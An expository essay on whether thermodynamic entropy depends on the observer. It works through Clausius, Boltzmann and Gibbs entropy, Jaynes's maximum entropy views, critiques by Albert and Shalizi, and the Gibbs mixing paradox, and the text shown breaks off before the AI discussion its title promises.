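# Is Thermodynamic Entropy Relative to the Observer, and What Follows for the Abstractions an AI Learns?

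## What does entropy measure, and what is in dispute?

Entropy is a physical quantity that rises when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, or when a gas spreads into an empty space. The physicist Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865, and it became central to thermodynamics, the science of heat, work and temperature. Later that century, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs related it to the motion of molecules. Their work grew into statistical mechanics, in which physicists try to explain how matter behaves in bulk from the mechanics of its smallest parts and some assumptions about probability.

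Chemists look up the entropy of hydrogen in tables, as they do its density. Physicists and philosophers have disagreed for well over a century about whether the entropy belongs to the hydrogen in the way the density does. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) presents entropy as more a reflection of human ignorance than a fact about the world. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) holds that what observers know has nothing to do with which way heat flows. The two sides share most of the mathematics, so this section begins with it.

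### Heat divided by temperature

Clausius's definition concerns changes in entropy:

dS = dQ/T

Here dQ is a small amount of heat that enters a body and T is the body's absolute temperature. The formula holds along a reversible path, a change so slow and free of friction that the body stays in equilibrium throughout and could retrace every step. Adding up dQ/T along such a path gives the change in *thermodynamic entropy* from its start to its end.

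Suppose 100 joules of heat leak from a large body at 400 kelvin into another at 300 kelvin. The hot body loses 100/400 = 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 100/300, or about 0.33, so the total rises by about 0.08. A leak in the other direction would lower the total, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, does not decrease. Clausius wrote that the entropy of the universe tends to a maximum.

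A gas that expands into an empty chamber takes in no heat, yet its entropy rises. To calculate the increase, we need a reversible path between the same initial and final states. In one such path, the gas slowly pushes out a piston while a heat bath keeps its temperature at T. If the volume doubles, an ideal gas of N molecules (which exert no forces on one another) draws heat NkT ln 2 from the bath, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Dividing by T gives an entropy increase of Nk ln 2, or 5.8 joules per kelvin for a mole of gas.

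Measurements of heat yield only differences in entropy. To get an absolute value, physicists add the third law, which sets the entropy of every substance to zero at absolute zero. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) argues that this zero of entropy is not just a convention. If chemists chose a separate zero for each substance, the equilibrium constants they calculate for reactions would disagree with the standard data.

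### Counting microstates

Statistical mechanics begins from the *microstate*, the complete physical state of a system. Specifying the microstate of a gas of n molecules takes 6n numbers, three for the position of each molecule and three for its momentum, so each microstate is a point in a 6n-dimensional space called phase space. An experimenter measures or controls only a handful of *macrovariables*, large-scale quantities such as volume, temperature or chemical composition. A *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that share the same values of the chosen macrovariables, and it contains an enormous number of them.

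The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes a scheme in which every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates divide phase space without gaps or overlaps. This is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means grouping microstates into classes and keeping track only of which class the system is in.

The *Boltzmann entropy* of a macrostate is

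S = k log W

where W is the volume of phase space that the macrostate takes up, or simply the number of its microstates where one can count them. (Max Planck, not Boltzmann, first put forward the formula, as *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020) notes.) For the gas that doubled its volume, it returns Clausius's answer. Each molecule has twice as much room as before, so W grows by a factor of 2 for every molecule, 2ᴺ in all, and k log 2ᴺ is Nk ln 2.

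Macrostates differ greatly in size. In a macroscopic system, according to Goldstein and colleagues, the thermal equilibrium macrostate usually fills more than 99.99% of the phase space available at a given energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this is not true in general, since in some systems the other macrostates together are larger than the equilibrium one. Where it is true, a microstate moving through phase space will almost certainly enter the equilibrium region, which explains why the system drifts towards equilibrium.

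*Generalized Stat Mech*, an online essay, derives a version of the second law just by counting microstates. Suppose that microstates evolve reversibly, so that no two ever turn into the same one, and that every microstate in macrostate A ends up in macrostate B. Then B must have room for all of A's microstates, so its W is at least as large as A's. The argument works only if each macrostate has one definite successor. Roulette wheels and Geiger counters break that condition because microscopic details decide their large-scale outcomes.

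An older difficulty is that the laws of mechanics allow any process to run backwards, as Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann in 1876. Henri Poincaré later proved that a system confined to a finite region of phase space must eventually return very close to its starting state. Physicists therefore commonly read the second law as a statement about probability. All 100 molecules of a gas could gather in the left half of their box, but the chance of finding them there at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰.

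### One hundred coins

A tray of 100 coins shows how W depends on the description. The coins are numbered, and a microstate is the full list of which are heads and which are tails. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The tray is in one particular microstate, with 40 heads among the first 50 coins and 10 among the last 50.

The same arrangement of coins has a different entropy under each of three descriptions. If we describe the tray by its total number of heads, the macrostate is "50 heads", and about 1.0 × 10²⁹ lists fit it. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and leaving out k gives the entropy in bits, where one bit is the information in a single toss of a fair coin. The entropy here is 96.3 bits. If we describe the tray by the number of heads in each half, the macrostate is "40 and 10", only 1.1 × 10²⁰ lists fit, and the entropy is 66.5 bits. If we record every coin separately, exactly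 one list fits, so the entropy is log 1, which is zero.

| Macrovariables | Entropy of the tray with 40 and 10 heads | Entropy of a tray with 25 and 25 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of heads | 96.3 bits | 96.3 bits |
| Number of heads in each half | 66.5 bits | 93.7 bits |
| Every coin separately | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the heads are spread evenly, counting them in each half instead of over the whole tray changes the entropy by less than 3 bits, and the difference hardly grows with the size of the tray. For 10²³ coins it would be about 38 bits out of 10²³, far too little for any instrument to detect. Goldstein and colleagues make a similar point about matter in general, that the arbitrariness in choosing macrostates becomes less important as the number of particles grows. But if four-fifths of the coins in one half are heads and one-fifth in the other, the two descriptions differ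 by roughly 0.28 bits per coin, however many coins there are.

Bits and joules per kelvin are both units of entropy. One bit equals k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *What Is Entropy?* (Baez, 2024), a short mathematical course, converts the tabulated entropy of hydrogen at standard temperature and pressure, 130.68 joules per kelvin per mole, to about 23 bits per molecule. Baez interprets those bits as information about the gas that people lack but could in principle learn.

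### The entropy of a probability distribution

The *Gibbs entropy* takes a probability distribution p over microstates as its starting point:

S = −k ∫ p log p

The integral runs over all of phase space, and the formula is k times the average of −log p. For the coins, the integral becomes a sum over lists. If p is spread evenly over the W microstates of a single macrostate, each microstate has probability 1/W, so −log p equals log W for each and the Gibbs entropy equals the Boltzmann entropy. The two also agree closely for large systems in thermal equilibrium. Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of uncertainty in information theory is the same expression without k.

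The difference lies in what has the entropy. A gas has a definite microstate, whether or not anybody knows it, so it has a definite Boltzmann entropy once someone has chosen the macrovariables. It does not "have a p" in the same way, as Goldstein and colleagues put it. The formula does not determine what p stands for, and they list several possibilities. It could express how strongly an observer believes that the gas is in each microstate, or how often each microstate occurs when a laboratory repeats the same preparation many times. It might also be a device for coarse-graining, which spreads probability over all the microstates that look like the actual one on the large scale.

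### Why the Gibbs entropy stands still

Liouville's theorem poses a serious problem for the Gibbs entropy, because it implies that the Gibbs entropy of an isolated system never changes. When all the microstates in a region of phase space evolve under the laws of mechanics, without outside interference, the region may bend and stretch, but its volume stays the same. Probability travels with the microstates, so the probability density p around each one also stays the same, and the average of −log p is constant. The Gibbs entropy of the gas that expanded into the second chamber therefore hasn't increased, whereas Clausius's formula gives an increase of Nk ln 2.

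Gibbs proposed coarse-graining to solve this problem. Coarse-graining divides phase space into cells, replaces the probability density p inside each cell with its average there, and computes the entropy from the smoothed distribution. Smoothing either raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged. As *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) describes, a region of phase space keeps its volume but can stretch into long, fine threads that reach distant parts of the space. As the threads pass through more cells, the coarse-grained entropy can rise.

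Suppose somebody knows only that the tray of coins has 40 heads in the first half and 10 in the second, and gives equal probability to all 1.1 × 10²⁰ lists that fit. The Gibbs entropy is 66.5 bits. Now apply a fixed rule that moves 25 particular coins from each half to the other without turning any over. Different lists always become different new lists, so there are as many possibilities as before and the Gibbs entropy is still 66.5 bits. But nearly all the new lists have close to 25 heads in each half. If we group them by those two counts and spread the probability evenly within each group, the resulting coarse-grained entropy is about 96.3 bits. A rule that only moved coins within their own half would have left the coarse-grained entropy at 66.5 bits however many times it was applied, so the increase requires the right kind of motion as well as smoothing.

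It is an open question under what conditions real systems move in the right way. Gibbs proposed that the dynamics must be "mixing", meaning that any region of phase space eventually spreads evenly over the whole space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a very demanding condition that many of the relevant systems fail to meet.

Others object to coarse-graining itself. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, dismissed the increase in coarse-grained entropy as a product of the smoothing, with no physical significance. By contrast, *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) argues that the unsmoothed Gibbs entropy is the right one to use only when it happens to agree with the coarse-grained one. The philosopher Katie Robertson finds two complaints in the literature. One is that coarse-graining makes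 the one-way character of these processes an illusion, and the other is that it makes this character anthropocentric, a reflection of human limits. Robertson blames both complaints on a poor but common justification for coarse-graining rather than on the procedure itself.

### Four meanings of "subjective"

Writers on entropy use the word "subjective" for at least four different things, one of which is the charge that entropy is "anthropocentric".

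The claim that entropy is relative to the observer can mean that it depends on what a particular person believes. If p in the Gibbs formula expresses a person's confidence, two people will assign different entropies to the same covered tray when only one of them has peeked. Similarly, in one of Baez's puzzles for students, someone tosses a trick coin that always lands heads five times and reports the result. The report carries no information for a listener who knows about the trick, but five bits for one who wrongly believes the coin is fair.

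Dependence on the chosen variables differs from dependence on what an observer knows. The tray with 40 heads in one half and 10 in the other has an entropy of 66.5 bits when heads are counted by halves, and this value is the same for the person who peeked, the person who did not, and a counting machine. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the dependence on variables in its definition of entropy, which is a function of the system's state, a measurement, and a prior estimate that encodes the constraints on the system. Not every measurement need yield a thermodynamic entropy. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses that term only when the coarse-graining corresponds to thermodynamic quantities.

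Whether to call this dependence subjective is partly a matter of taste. *What Is a Macrostate?* calls it subjective because it is a fact about people which quantities they can observe. *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) argues against the term because a set of macrovariables also describes how one physical system interacts with another, and that interaction happens whether or not anyone observes it.

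In a third sense, a quantity is relative to an agent if it depends on the operations the agent can perform, such as which pistons, membranes or magnetic fields it can use. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold calls such quantities means-relative, and attributes to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell the view that the distinction between heat and work is means-relative. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, quote Myrvold's warning that calling these quantities "subjective" would be misleading, since the limits on what an agent can do are physical. Two technicians who agree on all the facts about a gas may still differ in what they can do to it if only one of them has the right membrane.

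Entropy might also depend on human nature. Robertson and Prunkl borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that something is objective if it stays the same across perspectives. A flower looks different to a human and a bumblebee, so its look is not objective in this sense, even if all humans agree about it. Entropy would fail the same test if its value depended on the size of human bodies or the coarseness of human senses. Jaynes, following the physicist Eugene Wigner, called entropy an "anthropomorphic" concept. Even Goldstein and colleagues, who reject the view that entropy is about belief, accept that one aspect of it depends partly on human nature, because people decide what counts as looking the same on the large scale.

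An argument can settle the question in one of these senses without settling it in the others. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) defends the objectivity of thermodynamics by pointing out that a thermometer gives the same reading on the same kind of system whoever uses it. This is a good reply to the view that the reading depends on the user's beliefs, but it doesn't address the suspicion that a creature the size of a molecule would never have thought of building a thermometer.

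The philosopher David Wallace has complained that the freedom to choose macrovariables makes the Boltzmann entropy subjective too. Goldstein and colleagues reply that it is an objective answer to a question that people happen to find interesting. They accept the freedom to choose but deny that it should be called subjectivity.

Jaynes used two of the senses within a few lines of each other. He described the phase-space volume of a macrostate as a measure of the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and then, "perhaps more pertinent", of the experimenter's control over it. Ignorance concerns what someone believes, whereas control is an ability that something without beliefs, such as a thermostat, can have to a small degree.

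## Why did Jaynes hold that one crystal has many entropies?

Jaynes came to thermodynamics through information theory. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an introduction to his work, says that physicists in the mid-1950s thought poorly of Shannon's entropy because it had led to no new results. Jaynes thought Shannon's entropy explained why Gibbs's methods succeed. He set out that explanation in 1957, and in 1965 he added the claim that a single crystal has many entropies.

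### The maximum entropy principle

A physicist who has measured the energy of a gas still needs a probability distribution over its microstates, and many distributions fit the measurement. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle is to use the one with the greatest Gibbs entropy, because any other choice would assume information the physicist does not have.

Suppose a molecule can have an energy of 0, 1 or 2 units, and we know only that its average energy is 0.5. Here are three of the distributions that fit:

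| Probability of energy 0 | Probability of energy 1 | Probability of energy 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.30 bits |

The top row excludes an energy of 1 and the middle row excludes an energy of 2, though we have no evidence against either. The bottom row has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the right average. Each extra unit of energy there multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.43. Physicists call a distribution of this form canonical, and Gibbs had already used it to describe bodies at a fixed temperature. Jaynes derived it and the usual rules of calculation from the principle alone.

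Jaynes concluded that statistical mechanics is a kind of statistical inference rather than a physical theory. On this view, its predictions are the best anyone could make from the available data, even if an experiment contradicts them. A contradiction would show that the data had left out something relevant.

### Rochelle salt

The 1965 paper applies a similar idea to measurements of heat, which don't involve probability. Jaynes considered a crystal of Rochelle salt, a compound that develops an electric charge on its faces when squeezed or twisted. In one set of experiments, a physicist works with the crystal's temperature, pressure and volume. Adding up heat divided by temperature along reversible paths gives the entropy as a function of temperature and pressure. In another set, the physicist works with the temperature, one component of the strain (how far the crystal is bent out of shape)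 and one component of the electric polarisation. The same procedure now gives the entropy as a function of those three variables.

Jaynes held that entropy belongs to a thermodynamic system, meaning a physical object together with a chosen set of variables. In his words, "thermodynamics knows of no such notion as the 'entropy of a physical system'". One object corresponds to many thermodynamic systems, so the question "What is the entropy of the crystal?" has no answer until someone names the variables. He later made the same point with two imaginary kinds of argon.

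Each experiment uses only some of the crystal's variables, but Jaynes argued that we can't define a true entropy by using all of them together, because the list has no natural end. The strain can vary from place to place inside the crystal, and an experimenter with enough levers could control a thousand separate features of the pattern. The entropy would then depend on more than a thousand variables, and more levers would add more. The list would be complete only when the experimenter controlled the position of every atom, and at that point, Jaynes said, the notion of entropy collapses. Likewise, the tray of coins has zero entropy once we record every coin.

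In *The Many Faces of Entropy*, the mathematician Harold Grad (1961) had already rejected the idea that only the most detailed description is correct. Such a description would have to rest on either ultimate knowledge, which nobody can attain, or the best knowledge science has at the moment. If it rested on current knowledge, a discovery in a distant laboratory could change the entropy of a gas without the person studying the gas noticing anything.

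Grad held that different purposes call for different entropies. The oxygen and nitrogen in a wind tunnel may diffuse into each other, but an aerodynamicist can ignore this and use an entropy defined for air as a single gas. Someone who separates uranium isotopes cannot ignore diffusion, even though the molecules involved differ far less in mass than those of oxygen and nitrogen. A patch of sky may look uniform in the number and brightness of its stars, and so have a high entropy, until an astronomer records their colours and finds a strong pattern. Grad's rule was to use the largest entropy compatible with the information that is both known and relevant. He also warned against confusing a change in entropy caused by a new definition with one caused by a physical process.

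Grad let the individual's interests decide what is relevant, whereas Jaynes tied the crystal's entropy to what an experimenter measures and manipulates. Neither argument makes entropy a matter of opinion. Two laboratories that control the temperature, strain and polarisation of Rochelle salt should measure the same entropy function, whatever their staff believe. *Information in statistical physics* makes a similar point about probabilities, calling them "inter-subjective" because two observers in the same conditions will assign the same ones.

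The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a stronger claim, that entropy is a property of the observer, although it behaves so lawfully that it looks like a property of the system. He argues that if someone learned the position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of hot water, the water would be cold in the thermodynamic sense, and that person could draw work from it and leave an ice cube behind. But they would also need a device that could act on individual molecules. Without one, they could get no more work from the water than anybody else, and a thermometer would still read hot. The example therefore supports the view that entropy depends on the observer's knowledge and tools together, while the Rochelle salt example supports only the view that it depends on the choice of variables.

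### A short proof of the second law

If entropy depends on a choice of variables, it may seem odd that it obeys a law of nature. Jaynes offered a proof that it must. He began with what he called the experimental entropy, the one that Clausius's formula yields from measurements of heat. For a fluid in equilibrium, he showed that the Gibbs entropy of the canonical distribution changes by exactly this amount along any reversible path. An older formula of Boltzmann's, which uses only the probability distribution of a single molecule, fails the test because it leaves out the forces between molecules. The error grows in proportion to the size of the system. (Jaynes had no quarrel with S = k log W.)

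The proof concerns a system that exchanges no heat with its surroundings:

1. The system starts in equilibrium, where the canonical distribution describes it. Its Gibbs entropy and its experimental entropy are equal. Call their common value S₁.
2. An experimenter moves a piston or varies a magnetic field. The probability distribution evolves, but by Liouville's theorem its Gibbs entropy remains S₁.
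3. The system settles into a new equilibrium, and the experimenter measures its energy. If the evolved distribution predicts this energy correctly, it is one of the many distributions that fit the new measurement.
4. The new experimental entropy, S₂, is the Gibbs entropy of the canonical distribution for the new conditions. Since that distribution has the greatest Gibbs entropy of all those that fit, S₂ is at least as large as S₁.

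When the gas doubles its volume, the evolved distribution still has entropy S₁, but the canonical distribution for the whole container has entropy S₁ + Nk ln 2, and the increase matches Clausius's answer. The proof uses Liouville's theorem as a premise, even though the theorem had seemed to rule out the Gibbs entropy as an account of the second law.

All of the increase comes from replacing the evolved distribution with a canonical one, which throws away detail. Coarse-graining also throws away detail, but Jaynes rejected it as a basis for the second law because the smoothed and unsmoothed distributions give the same predictions for the macrovariables. The difference between their entropies therefore reflects how a physicist chose to divide phase space, and no measurement of the macrostate bears on it. In Jaynes's own proof, the measured quantities determine the new distribution, so nobody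 has to choose a cell size.

McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, gives a physical reason for using the canonical distribution, in addition to the one from inference. If the expanded gas touches a large heat reservoir at the same temperature, no net heat flows, so by Clausius's formula the entropy of the gas stays the same. But random disturbances from the reservoir smear out the fine structure in the probability distribution, and the Gibbs entropy rises towards the canonical value. For the entropy to be the same before and after contact, as Clausius's formula requires, it must have had the canonical value all along.

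### The law as a condition on repeatable experiments

Jaynes admitted that so short a proof does little to explain why the law holds, so he gave a second argument in terms of phase-space volume. An experimenter prepares a gas by fixing a few macrovariables. Each time they repeat the preparation, the microstate is different, and it varies at random over a region of phase space with volume W₁. (The exact boundary of the region hardly matters. Whether it contains 50% or 99% of the probability makes no difference to the entropy per particle in a very large system.)

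Let W₂ be the volume of all microstates that have the final values of the macrovariables, including those this experiment could not have produced. If the experiment gives the same result every time, W₂ must be at least as large as W₁ by the counting argument from *Generalized Stat Mech*, so entropy cannot fall.

In the coin example, about 1.1 × 10²⁰ lists have 40 heads in the first half of the tray and 10 in the second, but only 4.5 × 10¹² have 45 and 5. So no fixed rule for moving coins can take every tray with 40 and 10 heads to one with 45 and 5. At best, a rule will work for about one starting list in 24 million.

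*Jaynes on Entropy* gives the general form of this limit. If state B has less entropy than state A, a process that takes A to B succeeds with probability at most exp((S_B − S_A)/k). Even a tiny drop in entropy makes success extremely unlikely. When a body at room temperature gives up a millionth of a calorie of heat, its entropy falls by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ joules per kelvin. For a drop of that size in an isolated system, the limit is about exp(−10¹⁵).

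Under this argument, the phase-space volume measures how precisely an experimenter can reproduce a microstate, so Jaynes thought control might be more relevant than ignorance. The argument also extends the second law beyond equilibrium to any reproducible process, and he pointed out that experiments could test this.

Jaynes, however, restricted the conventional second law to processes that start from complete thermal equilibrium, because a system's past can affect its later behaviour in ways that its current macrovariables don't reveal. In the spin-echo experiment that Erwin Hahn published in 1950, a pulse lines up the magnetic nuclei in a sample, which then drift out of step until the sample has no net magnetisation. A second pulse in effect reverses their motion, and some time later the magnetisation returns. To somebody who arrived after the nuclei had drifted out of step, order would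 seem to appear spontaneously. The only practical test for complete equilibrium is to leave the system alone until its macrovariables have stopped changing for long enough, and experimenters can learn how long is enough only from experience. Grad concluded that someone with Hahn's equipment should use a more detailed entropy than someone without it.

### Does ignorance make milk disperse in coffee?

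The philosopher David Albert, in *Time and Chance*, objects to explaining thermodynamics by what people know. He argues that milk disperses in coffee whether or not anyone knows where its molecules are, so our ignorance of their positions can't help cause this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar complaint in a blog post, *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox! Get It Before It's Warm!* (2004). Water boiled a thousand years ago, when nobody knew it had molecules and so nobody could be uncertain about their state.

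Albert accepts that reasoning from ignorance gives the right answer. If a gas starts in one corner of a large container and we have no idea which microstate it will be in a second from now, it seems reasonable to treat all the possible microstates as equally probable. The gas has spread out in the overwhelming majority of them, so we expect it to spread out, and it does.

A follower of Jaynes can reply that the motion of the molecules, not anyone's beliefs, causes the milk to disperse, and that ignorance matters only when we ask what a person should predict. Likewise, the idealised observer whose uncertainty defines the entropy need not have existed a thousand years ago.

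This answers the charge of confusing beliefs with causes but does not explain why the predictions keep coming true. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Albert's book *Time and Chance* points out that if we adopted probabilities that made milk likely to unmix from coffee, we would quickly learn they were bad. So equal probabilities must reflect something about coffee as well as our ignorance of it. Albert takes them to be objective and to depend in some way on how often events actually occur.

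Jaynes's argument from reproducibility comes closer to an explanation because it begins with the physical claim that, when people repeatedly pour milk into coffee, the initial microstate varies at random over the whole region that fits their description. This claim could be false, and it is false of the spins in Hahn's apparatus just before the second pulse. Where it is true, it helps explain the dispersal without reference to anyone's beliefs, but the maximum entropy principle does not show that it is true. Albert's objection is therefore strong against the 1957 account, which treats statistical mechanics as only inference, and much weaker against the 1965 argument about control.

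His side also has a difficulty. Heat's flow from hot to cold is an objective fact, and in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019), Bricmont asks how there could be objective probabilities to explain it if the laws of classical mechanics are deterministic. In *Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics* (2013), Wallace notes that physicists who defended Boltzmann's results against objections such as Loschmidt's always ended up assuming something about probability. Physicists who regard statistical mechanics as a theory of how systems behave cannot say that these probabilities stand for ignorance. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) describes two alternatives. The probabilities may come from quantum mechanics, as Albert and Wallace have proposed in different ways, or they may be what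 Myrvold calls "almost objective".

### Should a careful observer see entropy fall?

Shalizi's main objection is that identifying entropy with uncertainty reverses the second law. *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (Shalizi, 2004) starts from three assumptions: that the microscopic dynamics are reversible, that an ideal observer updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, and that a system's thermodynamic entropy is this observer's uncertainty about its microstate. Between observations, the uncertainty stays constant because reversible dynamics preserve it. Each new measurement lowers it on average, unless the measurement is pure noise. So the entropy never rises on average, and it usually falls.

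In the coin-tray example, one person knew only that the halves held 40 and 10 heads, and their uncertainty stayed at 66.5 bits when 25 coins from each half changed places. Suppose this person counts again and finds 25 heads in each half. Only about a fifth of the lists they had thought possible give this result, so by Bayes' rule their uncertainty falls to 64.2 bits. A newcomer who knew the new counts but not the history would have an uncertainty of 93.7 bits.

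Jaynes's proof of the second law uses the entropy a newcomer would calculate, by applying the maximum entropy principle to the latest measurement and ignoring the earlier one. Shalizi calls this "quite without statistical justification". If we maximise entropy subject to both measurements, fewer distributions fit than fit the first alone, so the maximum cannot rise. Shalizi also accuses Jaynes of inconsistency, because Jaynes insisted on using the system's history to explain spin echoes.

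*Bayesian thermodynamics, measurements and the arrow of time* (2013) replies to Shalizi that the second law covers only closed systems, and a system that somebody keeps measuring is not closed. In *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2011) includes the observer in a broader version of the law, under which a system's entropy can fall only if it interacts with the observer and can rise only if it interacts with the environment. These replies show that a fall in uncertainty need not violate any law, but they don't give the right entropy for the coffee. If two bodies at different temperatures reach the same temperature while someone reads a thermometer, their total entropy rises by Clausius's formula, which doesn't include the entropy of the person reading the thermometer. In the post *Paradox! Stone-Cold Paradox!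 Get It Before It's Warm!*, Shalizi considers whether the observer might generate entropy by storing the data, and notes that the system's entropy would still fall.

An observer might ignore the past because it is too hard to calculate where every possible microstate has gone. Shalizi grants that this may be sensible for someone in a hurry, but whether it works would depend on properties of the dynamics such as mixing, and the Bayesian approach was supposed to avoid relying on those. Someone with a faster computer would also assign a lower entropy to the same cup of coffee.

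Shalizi prefers to give up the third assumption, that thermodynamic entropy is the observer's uncertainty, and says that someone who does so can still treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Jaynes had already largely given up this assumption in 1965. He took the final entropy to measure all the ways the final macrostate could arise, including ways the experiment could not have produced. An observer who remembers the experiment has less uncertainty than this entropy measures. The Boltzmann entropy, Shalizi's preferred definition, gives the same quantity as Jaynes's.

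Jaynes still needs a reason to ignore the history of the coffee but not the history of the spins. What the observer can control provides that reason. Someone who remembers pouring the milk in on the left cannot use that memory to unstir it with a spoon, whereas a physicist can use Hahn's pulses to bring the magnetisation back. Ignorance cannot be the reason, because the observer may remember both histories.

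## What does the mixing of two gases show?

People who can control a variable usually also know that it exists, so it is hard to tell whether entropy depends on their control or on their knowledge. The mixing of two gases helps to separate the two. Gibbs described a puzzle about mixing in the 1870s, and physicists now call it the Gibbs paradox. (They use the same name for a related puzzle about whether doubling the amount of a gas doubles its entropy.)

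### The entropy of mixing

A partition divides a container of volume V. Gas A fills the left side, which is a fraction f of the volume, and gas B fills the rest. Both have the same temperature and pressure, so A also makes up a fraction f of the n moles of gas in the container. When somebody removes the partition, the gases diffuse through each other until the mixture is uniform. No heat enters, and the temperature, pressure and energy stay the same. We need a reversible path to calculate the change in entropy, as we did for the gas that expanded into an empty chamber.

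Corti, in *Comment on "The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles"*, uses two movable membranes in place of the partition. One lets B through but blocks A, and the other lets A through but blocks B. The molecules of an ideal gas exert no forces on one another, so A pushes on the membrane that blocks it just as it would if B were absent. If A slowly pushes this membrane to the right-hand wall while a heat bath keeps the temperature constant, A expands from volume fV to volume V and its entropy rises by

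ΔS_A = fnR ln(V/fV) = −nR f ln f

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. Gas B then pushes the other membrane to the left-hand wall, and its entropy rises by −nR(1 − f) ln(1 − f). The *entropy of mixing* is the sum:

ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

For one mole of gas in total, divided into equal halves, the entropy of mixing is R ln 2, or about 5.76 joules per kelvin. If A makes up a tenth of the gas, it is about 2.70 joules per kelvin. In the units used for the coin tray, equal halves give exactly one bit per molecule, the information needed to say whether a molecule is an A or a B.

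The formula depends on the amounts of the two gases but not on what they are. The entropy of mixing is 5.76 joules per kelvin for hydrogen and xenon, and the same for two isotopes of neon. In *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances*, a treatise from the 1870s, Gibbs saw no limit to how closely two different gases could resemble each other, and the entropy of mixing would be the same however similar they were. But if both sides hold the same gas, the entropy does not rise. Sliding the partition back in takes no work and leaves the container just as it was at the start.

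In *Homogeneity and Identity in Thermodynamics*, Wills finds two puzzles. One is why the entropy of mixing drops suddenly to zero when the gases are identical, instead of shrinking gradually as they become more alike. The other is why the calculation doesn't also give 5.76 joules per kelvin for identical gases, even though their molecules spread from each half through the whole container too.

Corti's membranes resolve both. If the gases are identical, any membrane lets all of the molecules through or none of them. If it lets them through, the pressure is the same on both sides, so the membrane does no work, the gas draws no heat and the entropy doesn't change. *The Logic of Identity* (2014) points out that if the gases differ at all, thermodynamics assumes that a selective membrane exists. Gas A then does the full work of expansion, whether the membrane was easy or nearly impossible to make.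 Two slightly different gases yield as much work as two very different ones, because the calculation assumes that the membrane sorts perfectly.

Corti concludes that the entropy of mixing is zero for identical gases because nobody knows how to carry out a process that distinguishes their molecules by where they started, not because thermodynamics requires it. If we could track every molecule, and had a membrane that admitted only those that started on the right, the same calculation would give 5.76 joules per kelvin for oxygen mixing with oxygen. Corti accepts that such a membrane would have to gather information about each molecule that approached it, and that this would produce additional entropy.

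### What it takes to restore the gases

Gibbs explained the difference between the two cases by asking what it would take to undo the mixing. When different gases mix, we can separate them again and return them to their original volumes, but only by changing something else, for example letting heat pass from a warmer body to a colder one. When identical gases mix, we can't separate them at all. We say their entropy has not changed because we see no difference between the gas before and after mixing.

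In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) reconstructed this explanation from prose he found unusually obscure. To restore two different gases, we must return every molecule of A to the left side and every molecule of B to the right, though not to any particular position there. To restore two samples of one gas, we need only the right amount of gas on each side, whichever molecules it contains. Jaynes concluded that the sudden drop to zero comes from what people mean by "restore" and "reversible", rather than from a change in how the molecules behave.

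Suppose a gas has just 100 molecules, 50 from each side of the partition. After mixing, the chance that every molecule is in its original half at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, the same as the chance that all of them are in the left half. The chance that each half holds any 50 molecules is about 8%. Both probabilities are the same whether or not the gases differ. But to restore two different gases, every molecule must return to its original half, while identical gases need only an even split.

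Gibbs also concluded from this comparison that different gases are no less likely to unmix by themselves than identical molecules are to return to their original halves. The laws of mechanics allow both, so the impossibility of an uncompensated fall in entropy, he wrote, "seems to be reduced to improbability". Boltzmann later used this sentence as the motto for the second volume of his lectures on gas theory.

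Gibbs also imagined two gases that behave identically as gases, both separately and when mixed, but whose atoms are attracted differently to the atoms of some third substance. Mixing them would raise the entropy, even if every atom followed the same path as in another process that left the entropy unchanged. In this respect, Gibbs wrote, entropy "stands strongly contrasted with energy".

Jaynes took this to show that entropy is not a property of the microstate. Gibbs's comparison doesn't quite establish that, because a container with two kinds of atom differs physically from a container with one, however similarly the atoms move. A complete description of the microstate would include each atom's kind. Jaynes needed a case in which people assign two different entropies to the same gas.

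### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes supposed that argon is really a mixture of two kinds of atom, A1 and A2. They differ only in that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element so rare that nobody has discovered it, and A1 does not. Chemists today assign zero entropy to the mixing of two samples of argon, and all their measurements agree with this. A chemist might by chance have pure A1 on the left of a partition and pure A2 on the right, but would have no way of noticing.

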